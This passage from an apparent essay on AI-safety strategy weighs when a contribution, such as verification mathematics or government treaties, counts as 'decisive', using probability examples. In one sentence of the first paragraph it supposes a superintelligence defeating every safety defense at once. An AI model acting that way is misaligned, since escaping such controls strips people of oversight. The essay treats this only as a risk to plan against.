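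In practice, the conditions are not independent. Better verification can make governments more willing to sign an agreement, so one improvement may raise two factors. A superintelligence that defeats one defense may also be able to defeat the rest, so the total would be lower than the multiplication suggests.

A contribution can be useful without being necessary. If there are two independent ways to meet a condition, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%, and losing one lowers it to 50%. A very strict treaty could cut the power to the chips, which would make zero-knowledge proofs unnecessary. Some necessary contributions are also not decisive. Inspectors need electricity, but the power company's contribution isn't decisive because the electricity would be available anyway.

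It would be more useful to call a contribution "decisive" if it would otherwise be missing, nothing else could replace it, and it turns likely failure into likely success given what other people will probably do. Several contributions could be decisive at once, as when a safe opens only with two keys. This definition keeps most of Arbital's protection against strained arguments, since the paper about truck drivers would still not qualify, but it does not require any one contribution to save the world alone.

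Yudkowsky could accept all this and reply that the chance of meeting one of the other conditions is close to zero. If there is a 50% chance that the mathematics will be good enough and a 5% chance that governments will act, the chance of both is 2.5%. Perfect mathematics would only double that to 5%, while raising the governments' chance to 50% would multiply it by ten. Anyone who believes those numbers should work on persuading governments first, even though the mathematics is just as necessary.
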